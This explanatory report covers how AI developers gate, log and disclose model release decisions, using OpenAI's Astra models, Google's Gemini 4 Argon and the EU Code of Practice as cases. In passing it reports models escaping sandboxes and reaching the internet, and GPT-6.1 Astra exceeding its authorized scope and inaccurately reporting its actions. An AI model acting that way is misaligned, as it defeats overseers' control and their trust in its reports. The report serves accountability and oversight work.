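# Audit logs and outside notification of AI model release decisions

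## What a release gate is, and what it means to log or announce its decisions

A release gate is a check that an AI model must pass before its developer lets a wider set of people use it. A new model usually goes first to the researchers who trained it, then to the company's other staff, then to a few chosen customers, and finally to anyone who signs up. Before each step, somebody looks at the test results and decides whether the model may go further. This decision, called the gate outcome, can be to approve the model, reject it, approve it for some users only, or send it back for more work.

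An audit log is a time-ordered record of those decisions and of who had access to the model, its test results and the gate. The developer keeps it so that someone else can check it later. A notification is a message about a gate outcome that the developer sends outside the company without waiting to be asked. Inspection means an outsider reads the log, either on request or under a standing right to see it.

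Most of the published detail about gates comes from the safety policies of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, compares these policies. It notes that each policy is distinct but lists features that recur, including set times for evaluation (before deployment, during training and afterwards) and some form of internal and external oversight. OpenAI has published enough about one model, GPT-6 Astra, to trace it through its gates.

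### From the training run to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains, tests and uses the model inside sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what software can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organizations outside the company get access to it. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and the reviewers weigh different things at different stages. Early on, when nobody knows how well the model behaves, safety depends mostly on the sandbox and monitoring. Later it depends more on the model's behavior and on controls in the systems around it.

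For Astra, gates appeared before training had ended. In July 2026 two other OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, another AI company, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also paused reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Each decision to resume was in effect a gate, although it did not give any new group of users access to a model. By late September the company wanted to make such decisions routine.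 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

OpenAI made the gate before staff use stricter for Astra than for earlier models because of what testers had found. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out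 this level for Astra, given the strength of preliminary results. The company therefore added what it calls blocking alignment evaluations, which test whether the model behaves as intended and which it must pass before employees may use it. The model then went through a period of restricted use before staff could use Astra models more broadly as coding agents, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Staff use deserves its own gate because a badly behaved model could do real damage inside the company before customers have access to it. Employees can connect a model to the internet, the company's Slack channels, its code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's practices.

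On September 1 OpenAI announced the outcome of the last large gate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the Critical threshold, that the company had delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks, and that it now judged the safeguards sufficient for release. On September 3 OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organizations in a program called Daybreak Access. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Advanced cybersecurity work remained behind a further gate, and only a small group of testers could use the model for it at first. The model was therefore at two release stages at once, depending on its use. A statement that OpenAI "released Astra" on September 3 would leave out this difference.

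A model that has passed its last gate may need to be assessed again. The Preparedness Framework calls for a new assessment if the ways people can use an existing model change significantly and the old reports no longer reasonably apply. Such changes include letting customers retrain the model and publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

### Who takes part in the decision

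Evaluators first measure what the model can do. Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model undergoes automated tests before deployment, and the results go into a Capabilities Report. If those results leave doubt, a "deep dive" can follow, with expert attackers, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. For a model that crosses a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur and the protections against each, and assesses how well those protections work and how much risk remains. Severe harm here means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

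Evaluators can also come from outside the developer. Gray Swan, which builds tools that test AI systems by attacking them, worked with OpenAI on some of Astra's robustness tests. It can be hard for outsiders to tell who does the evaluating inside an AI developer at any given time. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

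Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions or stronger protections, but all of these are recommendations. What the framework calls OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them and can review decisions, require reports and, where necessary, have the board reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a second line of oversight for the European Union, by the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models there.

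An advantage of this arrangement is that one identifiable person answers for the release. The advisory group also can't stall a decision indefinitely, because the framework explicitly allows leadership to decide without the group's participation. The weakness is that the advice is less independent, since leadership appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any decision the group has to make. The board committee could correct a bad decision, but only if it learns of it, and the framework guarantees it "visibility into processes" but not notice of every disagreement. OpenAI's more recent description, from November 2026, is looser still, and says only that determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

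Only an internal record can show whether an approval followed a unanimous recommendation or overrode one, because the two look the same from outside. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports its advisory group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. That passage does not commit the company to documenting leadership's reasons for departing from the group's advice. The Frontier Governance Framework partly closes this gap by having the company document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail.

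### Gates and filters

AI companies use "block" in two senses. In the first, a software filter stops a single request or task within seconds, for one user at a time. Astra has several layers of this kind. The model itself refuses many harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests with adversarial prompts about hacking, it refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers watch for misuse. Other monitors read the model's reasoning and actions, and can halt a task that seems to exceed what the user authorized. OpenAI says that ChatGPT users may then be able to review the action and continue, while in software that calls the model directly, the task stops.

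At a gate, people decide whether to release the model as a whole to an entire class of users. If they block the proposed release, it stops until something changes, or permanently. Part of what they consider is evidence that the filters work. A gate's log has little in common with a filter's log, which grows with every flagged request and is full of customers' material. The gate's log might gain a handful of entries per model, most of them about the company's own conduct.

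An emergency stop is a reaction to something already going wrong, but a gate can govern the later decision to restart. That decision raises the usual questions about who made it and on what evidence. On September 20, 2026, a research model in training got around OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited internet access, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, IT之家 reported.

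### Logs, published reports, notifications and inspection

A system card, the safety document that OpenAI publishes with a new model, is a public report rather than a record of the release decision, and its contents can change after release. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September. It corrected health-test scores that a misconfiguration had distorted, reworked a section on how the model reasons about its graders, removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion", and added appendices on further models and a new product. A change log at the top discloses these revisions, which is good practice, but a reader of the revised card cannot see the chart that was there on release day. An audit log would keep the old entry and add the correction as a new one, because later readers need to know what information the decision-makers had at the time.

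Published reports also leave out some information by design. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI redact or summarize its public disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety. When the company announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough, it wrote "we believe" and did not name the advisory group, the executive who decided, or the date of the decision.

A notification goes to a particular recipient when a particular event triggers it. The most developed example is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025), called the EU Code here, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, a Model Report that justifies releasing a model. A Model Report therefore notifies the regulator of an approval, whatever else the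 company publishes. An incident report is instead triggered by something going wrong, whether or not a gate was involved. OpenAI also undertakes to send incident reports to the authorities where the law requires them.

Some announcements are hard to classify as voluntary or prompted. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model that its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope. CBS News noted that The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision first, so outsiders cannot tell from the order of events whether OpenAI would have announced it otherwise.

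Inspection lets outsiders partly choose what they look at. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they can see model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and can talk to the researchers responsible. This is far more than any notice would contain. But the list covers models and safeguards, and does not mention the advisory group's recommendations or leadership's decisions. An assessor could therefore learn a lot about whether Astra's monitors work but little about how the company decided to rely on them.

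### The two questions

For a later reader to check a release decision, the developer must record the rule in force on the day, the evidence, and the name of whoever decided that the evidence satisfied the rule. Astra shows why the published material may not be enough. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the guideline for a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity was to halt further development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it would revise the framework, and in September it released Astra, a Critical model, having described in general terms what the safeguards for such a model must achieve. The company may have adopted a full standard internally before development continued, treated the guideline as superseded, or made an exception. The September announcement is compatible with all three, and a reader would need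 the fuller record to tell which happened.

Telling outsiders about a release decision has both benefits and risks. A regulator who hears of an approval early enough can ask for the evidence before millions of people depend on the model. Other developers who hear of a block could learn about a problem they are about to meet. But news of a block could also reveal to attackers what the model can do, expose commercial plans, or make executives reluctant to record blocks if each one leads to press coverage. How much these risks matter depends on who is told and how much they are told. A confidential notice to a regulator raises fewer of them than a press release.

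## Approved, restricted, delayed, shelved or withdrawn: what counts as a gate outcome

A developer has to settle which gate outcome it has reached before it can log that outcome or tell anyone about it, and everyday words don't distinguish outcomes reliably. When OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, news outlets described the decision in three ways: *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (The Korea Times, 2026), *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (Mint, 2026) and *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). "Scraps" implies that the model will never be released, "pauses" implies that it will be released later, and "shelves" could mean either. Mint used "pauses" in its headline but opened the article by saying that OpenAI had scrapped its plans.

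More exact definitions can start from a proposal submitted to the gate to make a particular version of a model available to a particular group of people for particular uses. This version is called the candidate here. The gate has five possible initial outcomes, and an approval can later be withdrawn.

| Outcome | What the gate decides | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The candidate may go to the whole proposed group, for every proposed use. | Nothing, until the model or its use changes |
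| Approve with conditions | The candidate may go to the whole group, but only while the developer meets stated requirements, such as monitoring. | Whether the developer keeps meeting them |
| Restrict | The candidate may go to part of the group, or for some of the uses. | Whether and when the rest will follow |
| Delay | The gate postpones its verdict until a stated date or event. | The verdict |
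| Block | The candidate, as it stands, may not go to the group. | Whether a changed candidate could pass |
| Withdraw | People who already have access lose it, for a time or for good. | Whether they get it back |

One release can combine several outcomes. OpenAI's plan for GPT-6 Astra, which Fried reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026), restricted the model for advanced cybersecurity work and approved it with conditions for ordinary work. The conditions were added security measures, which Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, said might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

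Delays and blocks are easier to confuse, because the model stays where it is in both cases. A delay postpones judgment on the candidate until a stated time, whereas a block is a judgment that the candidate is inadequate. After a block, the developer has to change the model, its safeguards or the evidence before asking again.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on Monday, September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it that day in a statement from Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Jain said the model fell short in staying within its authorized scope and in how it reported its work to users. Rai reported that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions, and that it tended to go beyond its task without checking back. Mint also reported that it relied on external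 tools when this was unsafe. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but The Wall Street Journal did not say which.

The tests also found that GPT-6.1 Astra improved on earlier models by being less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task got hard. CBS News reported that Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. One change in training could plausibly have produced both results, since a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will sometimes do so when the obstacle is a missing permission.

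By the definitions above, this was a block, because OpenAI had tested the candidate, found it below standard and called off the planned launch. In November OpenAI wrote that it was "holding back" the model for lack of time to meet its standards, which sounds more like a delay. But a delay requires a date or an event that brings the model back to the gate.

Jain's statement strongly suggests, but does not confirm, that the model failed the release gate rather than the one for staff use. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", as quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. This fits OpenAI's separate reviews for staff use and for release. According to IT之家, the main worries for staff use are that the model gets around security limits, leaks data or sends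 sensitive information to unauthorized destinations. For release, OpenAI has to consider misuse and misbehavior at a much larger scale. A model can therefore pass the staff gate and fail the public one, so news that GPT-6.1 Astra was blocked from release does not show whether employees were using it.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Two days later Google announced a model that it would initially release only to a restricted group. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), Google's chief AI architect, described the model as "rolling out soon" and wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". At first only the US government and a vetted group of cybersecurity experts could use it, and Google gave the government early access voluntarily, according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The experts got access through Google's Fairwind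 program, which vets organizations, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to resell or share it. Google said paying customers would get access next but gave no date for a public release, Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported.

"Restricted" is the right word for this outcome, because a hospital's security team inside the program could reasonably have disputed "blocked", and a student outside it could reasonably have disputed "approved".

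On October 13 Google widened access, giving the same model another outcome. Developers and businesses could now pay to use it, as could subscribers to two of Google's paid plans, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. People who use Gemini for free still could not, although Kavukcuoglu's second post, also called *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), had the page title "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". The exclusion of free users may well have been commercial, since Digital Trends calls access a perk of the paid plans. If so, it was not a gate outcome. A log should distinguish limits that the safety gate imposed from limits that the sales department chose, because only the former need a safety decision to lift them.

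Argon also came in more than one configuration. Trusted security specialists and Google's internal teams were to get it without the safeguards that normally apply to its cyber capabilities, according to StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon*, a Romanian news report. A later reader could not tell from the entry "Argon: approved" whether Google had approved the model with or without those safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the Fairwind program among the model's mitigations, which suggests that Google considers limiting who has access part of making the release safe.

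A gate outcome has to specify the threshold it refers to, even when the outcome is a pass. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi notes that Argon's model card, a short public summary, reports that the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", while the summary of its frontier safety assessment cannot rule out that the model has reached various danger thresholds. Both can be true, because reaching a capability threshold may call for stronger safeguards without forbidding release.

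### Measure 4.2 of the EU Code

The EU Code ties outcomes like these to a judgment about risk. Under Measure 4.2, developers who have signed the Code proceed with developing a model, placing it on the market or using it only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale ones, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. If the risks are not acceptable, or the developer can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it has to withhold the model from the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. Before going further, it also has to put safety or security mitigations in place, then identify and analyze the risks again and decide whether they are acceptable.

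Most of the outcomes in the table have a counterpart in the measure. It has no separate word for a delay, so withholding covers both a block and a delay. Withdrawal and recall both fall under "withdraw". Because the measure applies to development and use as well as to sale, stopping a training run can also be an outcome. The last step leads back to the risk decision, so the Code treats a block as one round in a series. A log that keeps only the latest verdict would lose the earlier rounds, including the risk that the mitigations were meant to reduce.

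Some blocks fall outside the measure. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra to its own standards for safety and alignment, and Jain did not say in the statement that the company had found a systemic risk unacceptable. The log needs to show which kind of rule led to the decision, or a regulator may count blocks unrelated to the Code and miss relevant ones.

### Hard cases

Google was supposed to launch a model called Gemini 3.5 Pro but released Argon instead, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Google had said in September that it no longer planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reported. Neither article mentions a safety verdict. If nobody submitted the model to a gate, there is no gate outcome. If somebody did, the entry should close as "dropped by the developer", so that the decision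 isn't attributed to the gate. In a log with only "approved" and "blocked", Gemini 3.5 Pro would either be missing or look like a safety failure that may never have occurred. Worse, a team that hears informally that its model is going to fail could pull it the day before the verdict, and the company's record would show no block. There is no evidence that this happened with Gemini 3.5 Pro.

A delay with no end date is harder to classify. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and did not say when it would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI said it would first use smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behavior, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over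 cyber risks* (2026) reported. The hold counts as a delay, and therefore as an outcome, because a stated event would end it. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28 while still holding back some smaller experiments, according to The Straits Times. If a log allowed only the entries "blocked" and "approved", nobody could use it to check whether OpenAI had gathered the promised evidence before restarting.

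A delay with no end date and no condition for release should count as a block from the first day. Otherwise a company could delay a model indefinitely and truthfully report that it has never blocked one.

Staff may also be using a model that the public can't have. When Google announced Argon, thousands of its employees were already using it for programming and research, according to InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Greek news report. It was helping to rewrite large parts of Google's software, including more than 800,000 lines for the core of an operating system, though StartupCafe notes that such rewrites go through audits and testing before Google uses them. Argon therefore had two outcomes, approval for staff and restriction for everyone else. Calling it only "blocked" would suggest that it was idle, when it was changing code that other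 systems depend on.

A staff gate can also have outcomes when no release is being considered. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. This was a withdrawal, but a log of only public releases would omit it. A government can also force a withdrawal, as the US government briefly did with two Anthropic models in June. The log entry should then state that the government made the decision, rather than the developer's staff.

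Suppose next that a developer retrains a blocked model and tries again. OpenAI could do this with GPT-6.1 Astra. On the day OpenAI confirmed the block, a spokesperson said that more models would be released soon, but didn't say how they were related to Astra. The retrained version is a new candidate, so it has no outcome until it has gone through the gate. The old block stays on record but doesn't apply to the new version. The log entries for the two models should refer to each other, even if the new model has a new name. Given the trade-off that Jain described, reviewers would also want to know whether retraining had fixed the scope problem by making the model lazy again.

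A reader also needs to know how many attempts came before a pass. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe candidate one time in twenty, and its errors are independent, a developer that submits five unsafe candidates in turn has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of getting at least one through. A reader who sees only the final "approved" would assume 5%. The true figure could be lower than 23%, because retrained versions of one model resemble each other and the errors would not be independent. It could also be higher, if the developer trains the model with the test in mind.

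The last difficulty is a rule that changes shortly before the decision. For example, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in the weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* does not suggest that OpenAI moved a threshold so that a model could pass. The company had a respectable reason for the rewrite, since much of the text dated from 2023 and OpenAI considered it obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. New rules can also be stricter than old ones.

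If the rule changes while a candidate's review is open, the review still has an outcome, but that outcome can be understood only alongside the version of the rule that produced it. Reporting only "approved" leaves out the version, as OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6 Astra did. A simple fix is to judge the candidate under both versions and log both results. If the candidate passes under both, the change made no difference to this decision. If it passes only under the new rule, a later reader knows to ask why the developer changed it.

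### When the entry should open

Much of what a gate does happens before any verdict. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had many other times asked for information or more data before the final review, as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's governance. A log that starts at the verdict might include the two formal requests but would probably leave out the rest, although a request for more data can change a release as much as a formal delay.

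The developer should therefore open a log entry when somebody submits a candidate, recording the version, the proposed users and uses, and the rule in force. The entry stays open through any delay until the developer records an outcome or notes that it dropped the candidate. If the developer drops a model without noting it, the entry remains unfinished. The log also shows any change to the rule while the entry is open.

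Teams might delay submitting a model until informal tests look good, so submission can't depend only on a form that the team chooses to fill in. A model should count as submitted at the earliest of three events: a request for review, the start of any test whose results will count toward the gate decision, or a promise to anyone outside the company that the model will be released. Under this rule, GPT-6.1 Astra would have had an entry by the time the tests that stopped its release began, and Gemini 3.5 Pro would have had one as soon as Google promised it to customers.

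Developers could open the log even earlier, at the start of training. OpenAI has argued for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and such a rule would record candidates that a team drops early. But developers train many versions they don't intend to release, and logging each one would make the few that matter hard to find. It seems better to keep training documents separately and attach them when a candidate reaches the gate. A decision to resume a halted training run is different, because the proposal is to continue the run itself. Developers should open that entry when someone asks to restart the run, before deciding whether to allow it.

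## What the record of a release decision should contain

A decision record is a closed log entry. A stranger reading it years later should be able to tell, without interviewing anyone, whether the decision followed from the evidence. Besides an entry number and a time, the record needs eleven fields.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact version, with file hashes | Which model did the gate judge, and did people later get that same model? |
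| Proposed scope | Who would get the model, how many of them, and for what? |
| Tests, with versions and results | What did the developer measure, and how? |
| Threshold, with its version | What result counted as good enough that day? |
| Outcome | What did the gate decide? |
| Decider | Who made the decision, and what gave them the authority? |
| Reasons | Why did the evidence justify this outcome? |
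| Conditions and expiry | What has to stay true, and when does the decision lapse? |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and why? |
| Overridden advice | Did the decider depart from a formal recommendation? |
| Previous decision | Which earlier decision does this one follow or replace? |

Most developers probably have most of this information already, but not in one place. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer toward an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model gave the advice, what instructions it had at the time and who had approved it. At many companies, investigators would have to piece this together from experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

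### The model and its proposed users

A name does not identify a model precisely enough. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under the same name. A file hash removes the ambiguity. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the testers tested the same file.

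The record needs a hash of the model's configuration in addition to the hash of its weights. The configuration includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation), the filters and the list of tools that the model may use. When a version of GPT-4o misbehaved in April 2025, OpenAI's first remedy was to change the system prompt, which changed the model's behavior but left its weights exactly the same. Ojewale and colleagues log similar settings whenever a developer deploys a model. They don't try to preserve every minor one, but aim to keep enough for a later reader to see when a change in settings might explain a change in behavior.

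The scope field should give numbers where possible, because a "pilot" can grow without anyone deciding that it should. Even a small trial needs its own decision record, because it gives users the candidate before the launch decision. For example, before launching an update, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's.

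### Tests and thresholds

*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) specifies a gate as software that takes a set of measurements from a team and returns one of three decisions: pass, block or throttle. Throttling lets the model through at reduced scale, for example because running it would exceed a carbon budget, and is closest to what the previous section called "restrict". The gate returns reasons with each decision, each consisting of a metric, its measured value, the threshold and the identifier of the rule that set the threshold. It also returns a list of evidence files, with a hash and a signer for each.

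Those four items are usually enough for a reader to check a verdict, but not in one of Catapang's own examples. A customer-service chatbot recommends refunds in 65% of cases for one group of customers and 55% for another, a difference of 0.10. The rule flags differences greater than 0.1, so it should not flag a difference of 0.10, but Catapang writes that the gate would. This is probably a slip, but a reader who had only the value and the threshold could not tell whether the gate had worked correctly. The record should also state whether a result exactly on the threshold passes, and give the value before rounding.

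A single value also hides how uncertain it is. If a model fails 2 tests out of 100, its true failure rate could easily be half that or twice that. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, deals with this uncertainty for one common decision, whether to replace a model with an updated version. The method starts from the fact that when the old and new models give the same answer, they are equally right or wrong. Only the disagreements can make the new model worse. If the two disagree on 0.8% of inputs, the new model's error rate can be at most 0.8 percentage points higher, whatever the correct answers are. In symbols,

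|Δ| ≤ Bρ,

where Δ is the change in average loss (a score for mistakes), ρ is the rate of disagreement and B is the largest loss that one answer can cause, which is 1 if the developer simply counts errors.

The developer chooses a tolerance ε, the largest worsening it will accept. It then runs both models on the same inputs and keeps an upper estimate of ρ. If B times that estimate falls below ε, the update passes without anyone looking up a correct answer. Otherwise, people label a sample of the disagreements, and the developer uses the labels to maintain an interval that should contain Δ. The developer declares the update safe once the whole interval lies below ε, and a regression once the whole interval lies above zero. Unlike ordinary intervals, the ones Balachandran uses stay valid even if the developer checks them after every label and stops as soon as it can decide.

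Each audit produces an evidence record with the tolerance, confidence level, final intervals, verdict, stopping time, number of labels, method for choosing which inputs to label, and separate results for each slice of the traffic, such as each language. A third party can use the logged increments, which are the individual differences that went into the interval, to recompute when the interval crossed the boundary. If the developer keeps these increments as well as the summary, a reader of Balachandran's record can check where a value came from, while a reader of Catapang's can see only that a value of 0.12 exceeds a threshold of 0.1.

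Recomputing a verdict checks the arithmetic but not the labels. If the labelers were wrong, the verdict will be wrong too, and recomputing it won't reveal the error. The guarantee also fails if the developer decides what to label after seeing the outcomes, for example by picking cases that users complained about, so the record has to show how the procedure chose its sample.

Of the three schemes, only Balachandran's comes with measurements. Balachandran replayed more than 14,000 streams of inputs over 785 pairs of old and new models. In the main set of 4,290 streams, the interval missed the true value once, although the method allows misses in 5% of streams. The method raised an alarm in 651 of the 660 streams where the new model was worse by at least two percentage points, and it raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities. At a tolerance of 1%, 56% of the harmless updates passed without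 any labels. When the inputs changed in sudden bursts, the standard version missed a moving target in 15.9% of streams.

These results don't transfer directly to a frontier release gate. The largest language models in the experiments had 1.4 billion parameters and did classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The guarantees don't cover open-ended answers that a person or another model has to judge, which make up much of what a frontier gate tests. Balachandran also didn't test whether outsiders can in practice recompute a verdict from the record.

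Catapang deliberately reports no results, explaining that this avoids adjusting thresholds after seeing the outcomes. The paper instead sets out a plan to run 150 proposed changes and 40 incidents through the gates and compare the gates' results with the verdicts of reviewers who haven't seen those results. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a working Python library, which shows that software can collect such records during ordinary development. They call the extra effort modest but do not measure it, and they leave the question of how auditors would use the logs to later research.

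### Who decided, and what kind of decision it was

Ojewale and colleagues propose a scheme in which every event has the same core fields, whether software or a person created it. These fields are an event identifier, a timestamp, the system and the actor involved, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form "details" field, and two hashes that link the event to the one before it, which makes later changes detectable. A digital signature is optional.

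Most of the eleven fields above would have to go into "details". This makes the scheme easy to adopt, but two companies could both follow it and still produce logs that nobody can compare. Ojewale and colleagues address this by adding profiles, which list further required fields and constraints for a particular sector. The eleven fields could form a profile for release gates.

People write three types of event. An Approval authorizes something, such as using a dataset, deploying a version of a model or widening its release. A RiskWaiver permits a departure from a standard control, within a stated time or scope. An Attestation is a statement somebody vouches for, such as "the evaluation is complete" or "the license allows the planned use." Each event records the owner of the decision, a rationale or statement, what the event applies to, and any constraints and supporting documents.

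The record should separate waivers from approvals. An approval means the candidate met the requirement, and a waiver means it did not but may proceed anyway. In a log with only approvals, a model that passed its tests looks the same as one that failed and was released anyway. A waiver entry would also have shown whether OpenAI made an exception for GPT-6 Astra.

As an example of a profile, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems might need an Approval event in scope before any DeploymentCompleted event. Software could enforce this by checking that each deployment has an earlier approval for the same model and users. The check would catch a deployment that nobody approved, that someone approved only afterward, or that went to customers with approval only for staff. It would miss a careless approval. It would also miss an approval by someone without the authority to give it, unless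 the profile listed who may approve. The rule is only a suggestion so far, and the checking function they describe in their library verifies the chain of hashes, not the order of approvals and deployments.

The decider field should name a person and cite the part of the company's policy that lets that person decide. "The safety team" is not specific enough, because nobody can question a team about its reasoning. For an automated gate, the field should name whoever set the threshold, since the gate only compares two numbers. Catapang acknowledges that a company could choose lenient thresholds to avoid blocking anything, and relies on documented justifications and independent review to discourage this.

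### Reasons, and when they stop holding

It is easy to fill the reasons field without saying anything, for example with "the benefits outweigh the risks". The most specific official guidance on what to write is in the EU Code, part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Its Measure 7.2 sets out what the Model Report must say about the decision to proceed:

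- a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the developer made the decision, including whether outside parties such as governments had any input, and whether and how independent evaluators did

It is especially useful to record in advance what would invalidate the justification, because this shows when the reasons stop applying. For example, a developer might accept a risk because customers cannot retrain the model. That reason stops applying when the developer starts to offer retraining, regardless of the date on the approval. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its report when one of the stated conditions comes true. These conditions should also appear in the decision record's conditions field, where the people who run the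 model will see them.

Developers can't easily wait until after a release to write down their reasons for it. The AI Office may let a developer it considers to be acting in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, but the developer must still send an interim version with the Measure 7.2 material without delay.

Under Measure 7.3 of the EU Code, developers also report all relevant test results, explain how they scored them and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A decision record could usefully include similar samples, because readers can often learn more about what a test measures from real examples than from its name and score.

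Measure 7.2 is titled "Reasons for proceeding", and the Code has no counterpart for reasons for not proceeding. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so a developer that permanently blocks a model may never have to write one. The nearest requirement is in Measure 10.1, under which developers must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. Blocking a model over systemic risk surely counts as a key decision, but the measure does not specify what the record should contain, and developers can wait until the AI Office asks before compiling the information.

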